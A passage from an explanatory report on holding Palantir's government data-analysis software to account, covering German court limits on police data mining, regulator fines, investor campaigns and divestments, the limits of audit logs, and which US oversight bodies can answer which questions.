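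The court therefore set a higher legal threshold for more intrusive analysis. How intrusive the analysis is depends on the amount and type of data and on what the software may do with it. A search for one licence plate in a few files is less intrusive than an open-ended search for patterns across every police database. For the most intrusive analysis, police need facts that point to a sufficiently specific danger to something especially important, such as someone's life or freedom. Legislators can set a lower threshold only if they also limit the data and methods.

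Both states' laws failed this test because they let police analyse data to prevent certain crimes without requiring a specific enough danger, and put few limits on the data or the method. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its provision and imposed stricter conditions in the meantime.

The court ruled on both states' laws, not on Palantir's product, so a state could keep the software if it passed a narrower law. Hesse revised its law in 2023 and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria passed a law for its own Palantir-based system in 2024, which GFF challenged in 2025, and Baden-Württemberg passed one in 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds* says less precisely that the court ruled the use of Palantir's technology unconstitutional in both states. The Centre also reports that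 other parts of Germany have begun to reject Palantir. Each state's current position depends on its police law and any pending complaints.

The US argument over bought location data is mainly about how the government obtains each record. Under the German court's reasoning, the government would have to justify combining the records even if it bought them lawfully. This addresses Amodei's concern that AI can turn many harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life. The weakness of the German approach is that someone still has to check whether police respect the thresholds in each search.

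### What privacy regulators can do

European data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit, and many can inspect police systems as well as companies. In 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building an illegal database of faces. Clearview said it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and called the decision unlawful and unenforceable. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no offices or assets in the regulator's territory.

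The United States has no equivalent with power over both companies and federal agencies. The FTC can act against a data broker but not against ICE for buying from one. The privacy office that reviews DHS's systems is part of DHS.

### What investors have tried

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, oversees five public pension systems that together manage about $311 billion and own Palantir shares. In February 2026 he asked Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the human rights risks in its work for DHS and ICE, and to publish the findings that weren't commercially sensitive.

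In his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026), New York City Comptroller Levine pointed out that Palantir said in 2020 that it had "purposefully" declined to contract with ICE's deportation branch. The company has since expanded its work with that branch. Levine also noted that the board had no lead independent director and that its governance committee had no publicly named chair. He argued that independent directors usually learn about risks from management, so an outside assessment would give them another source. He cited Airbnb and Uber as companies that had commissioned similar reviews.

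Levine asked for a written reply, but Palantir does not appear to have published one. The company has answered earlier human rights allegations, including in letters in 2020 and 2025, and says it already assesses risks in its work.

In May, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre contacted 14 investors linked to Palantir, and nine responded. Some said they had written to the company, held private talks with it or voted against its directors. The New York State Common Retirement Fund warned that companies tied to immigration enforcement could face legal and reputational risks, and could lose contracts if policy changed.

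Shareholders then voted down three proposals at Palantir's annual meeting on 3 June. The proposals asked for a report on how Palantir checks the human rights risks of its defence products, a published human rights impact assessment, and regular disclosure of political spending. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported two of them.

Because the founders control nearly half the votes, a proposal they oppose is almost certain to fail. Suppose they vote against it with the same weight they have in electing directors, and other shareholders cast 80% of their votes, all in favor. The proposal would still get only about 44% of the votes cast.

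The overall result is therefore weak evidence of what outside shareholders want. US companies have to report vote totals to the SEC on Form 8-K within four business days of a meeting. A researcher can subtract the founders' votes from the total to estimate how much support a proposal had among other shareholders.

Several investors have sold their shares instead:

| Investor | When | What it did |
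|---|---|---|
| Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager | 2024 | Sold over Palantir's sales to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territories |
| KBC and Degroof Petercam | March 2026 | Reportedly removed Palantir from their sustainable funds |
| Argenta, a Belgian bank | March 2026 | Reportedly removed it from all its funds |
| ABP, a Dutch pension fund | April 2026 | Sold, citing risk, cost and sustainability |
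| Cardano, an investment manager | First quarter of 2026 | Cut its holding by 5.9 million shares, or 89.4% |

Cardano sold about 0.25% of Palantir's shares. A sale like this doesn't take money out of the company, because another investor buys the shares. The seller also loses its vote. Enough sales could lower the share price, which matters to executives and staff who are paid partly in shares. The Centre quotes an industry report that linked a 5.76% fall in the price around the June meeting to the failed proposals. The evidence for that link is weak, because the founders' votes had made the result easy to predict and share prices move for many reasons.

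Investors have occasionally used the courts to get companies' internal records. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that KT4 Partners, an early investor in Palantir, was entitled to some company emails to investigate suspected wrongdoing. That dispute was about investors' rights, and Delaware has since narrowed the records shareholders can demand. A shareholder probably couldn't get ICE's search logs this way, because the logs concern a customer's operations.

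### Whether audit logs prevent abuse

Palantir says its access controls and audit logs guard against misuse. In a shareholder letter that Levine quotes, the company also presented its software as a protection against "unconstitutional intrusion" by the government into people's private lives.

An access control checks a user's permissions before showing a record, and a log records who searched, when, and for what. Together they can stop a clerk from opening a sealed file and help catch an officer who looks up a former partner. These are advantages over a spreadsheet, which anyone can copy. But they only cover activity inside the system. When ICE shared a Medicaid file with Palantir in a Teams chat, a log inside ICE's enforcement systems wouldn't have recorded the message.

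The agency also decides who gets access. If it permits thousands of officers to search a sensitive dataset, the software will let them. A log can show that an officer drew a shape around a neighbourhood in ELITE, but it will not mark the search as abuse if ICE's rules allow it.

A log that nobody can alter may still contain a false reason for a search, so an auditor has to compare the log with case files. For example, the auditor could pick 500 searches at random and check whether each had a genuine case behind it. If all 500 did, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all searches were improper. In a system with a million searches a year, that would still allow for up to 6,000 improper ones, so the auditor should also look for warning signs, such as searches for colleagues or repeated searches with no case number.

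The logs can check the agency as well as its staff only if someone independent reviews them. DHS's experience with location data shows that logs can exist for years without supervisors reading them. Even the audit that lawmakers requested in April would have been internal. An inspector general could examine ICE's Palantir logs, and a court could order ICE to produce some of them, but no outside body is publicly known to review them regularly. The DHS inspector general's current audit of personal data may cover these logs, but its public description doesn't establish that.

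The companies often answer criticism by pointing to democratic control. In *How Surveillance Firms Use 'Democracy' As a Cover for Serving ICE*, Cox (2025) reports that several sources connected to Palantir and Flock said the companies use their professed commitment to democracy to avoid responsibility. One source called this "classic double speak". Elected governments should set policy, as the companies argue, but voters and legislators can't judge how an agency uses a system if the agency won't tell them. Palantir's logs would be a more convincing safeguard if an outside auditor published their contents.

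### Which body can answer which question

| Question | Best-placed body | What it would need | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it lawful? | Court | The search or transfer, the law behind it, and someone entitled to sue | People may not know they were affected |
| Was it accurate? | Inspector general or GAO | A random sample of results, the original documents and what officers found | Slow, and can only recommend changes |
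| Did an official have a conflict of interest? | Inspector general, or a congressional committee for White House staff | Calendars, emails, recusals and waivers | The White House may resist |
| Was it worth the money? | GAO | Payments, results and the cost of alternatives | Usually needs a request from Congress |
| Did staff misuse it? | Inspector general | Audit logs and matching case files | Depends on what the system recorded |

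Members of the public can't order any of these investigations, but they can report suspected misuse to an inspector general's hotline or ask a member of the relevant committee to request a GAO audit. A request is more likely to succeed if it identifies the system, the contract number and the record needed to answer the question. For example, investigators can more easily find out whether anyone has compared ELITE's addresses with the results of officers' visits than whether Palantir is dangerous.
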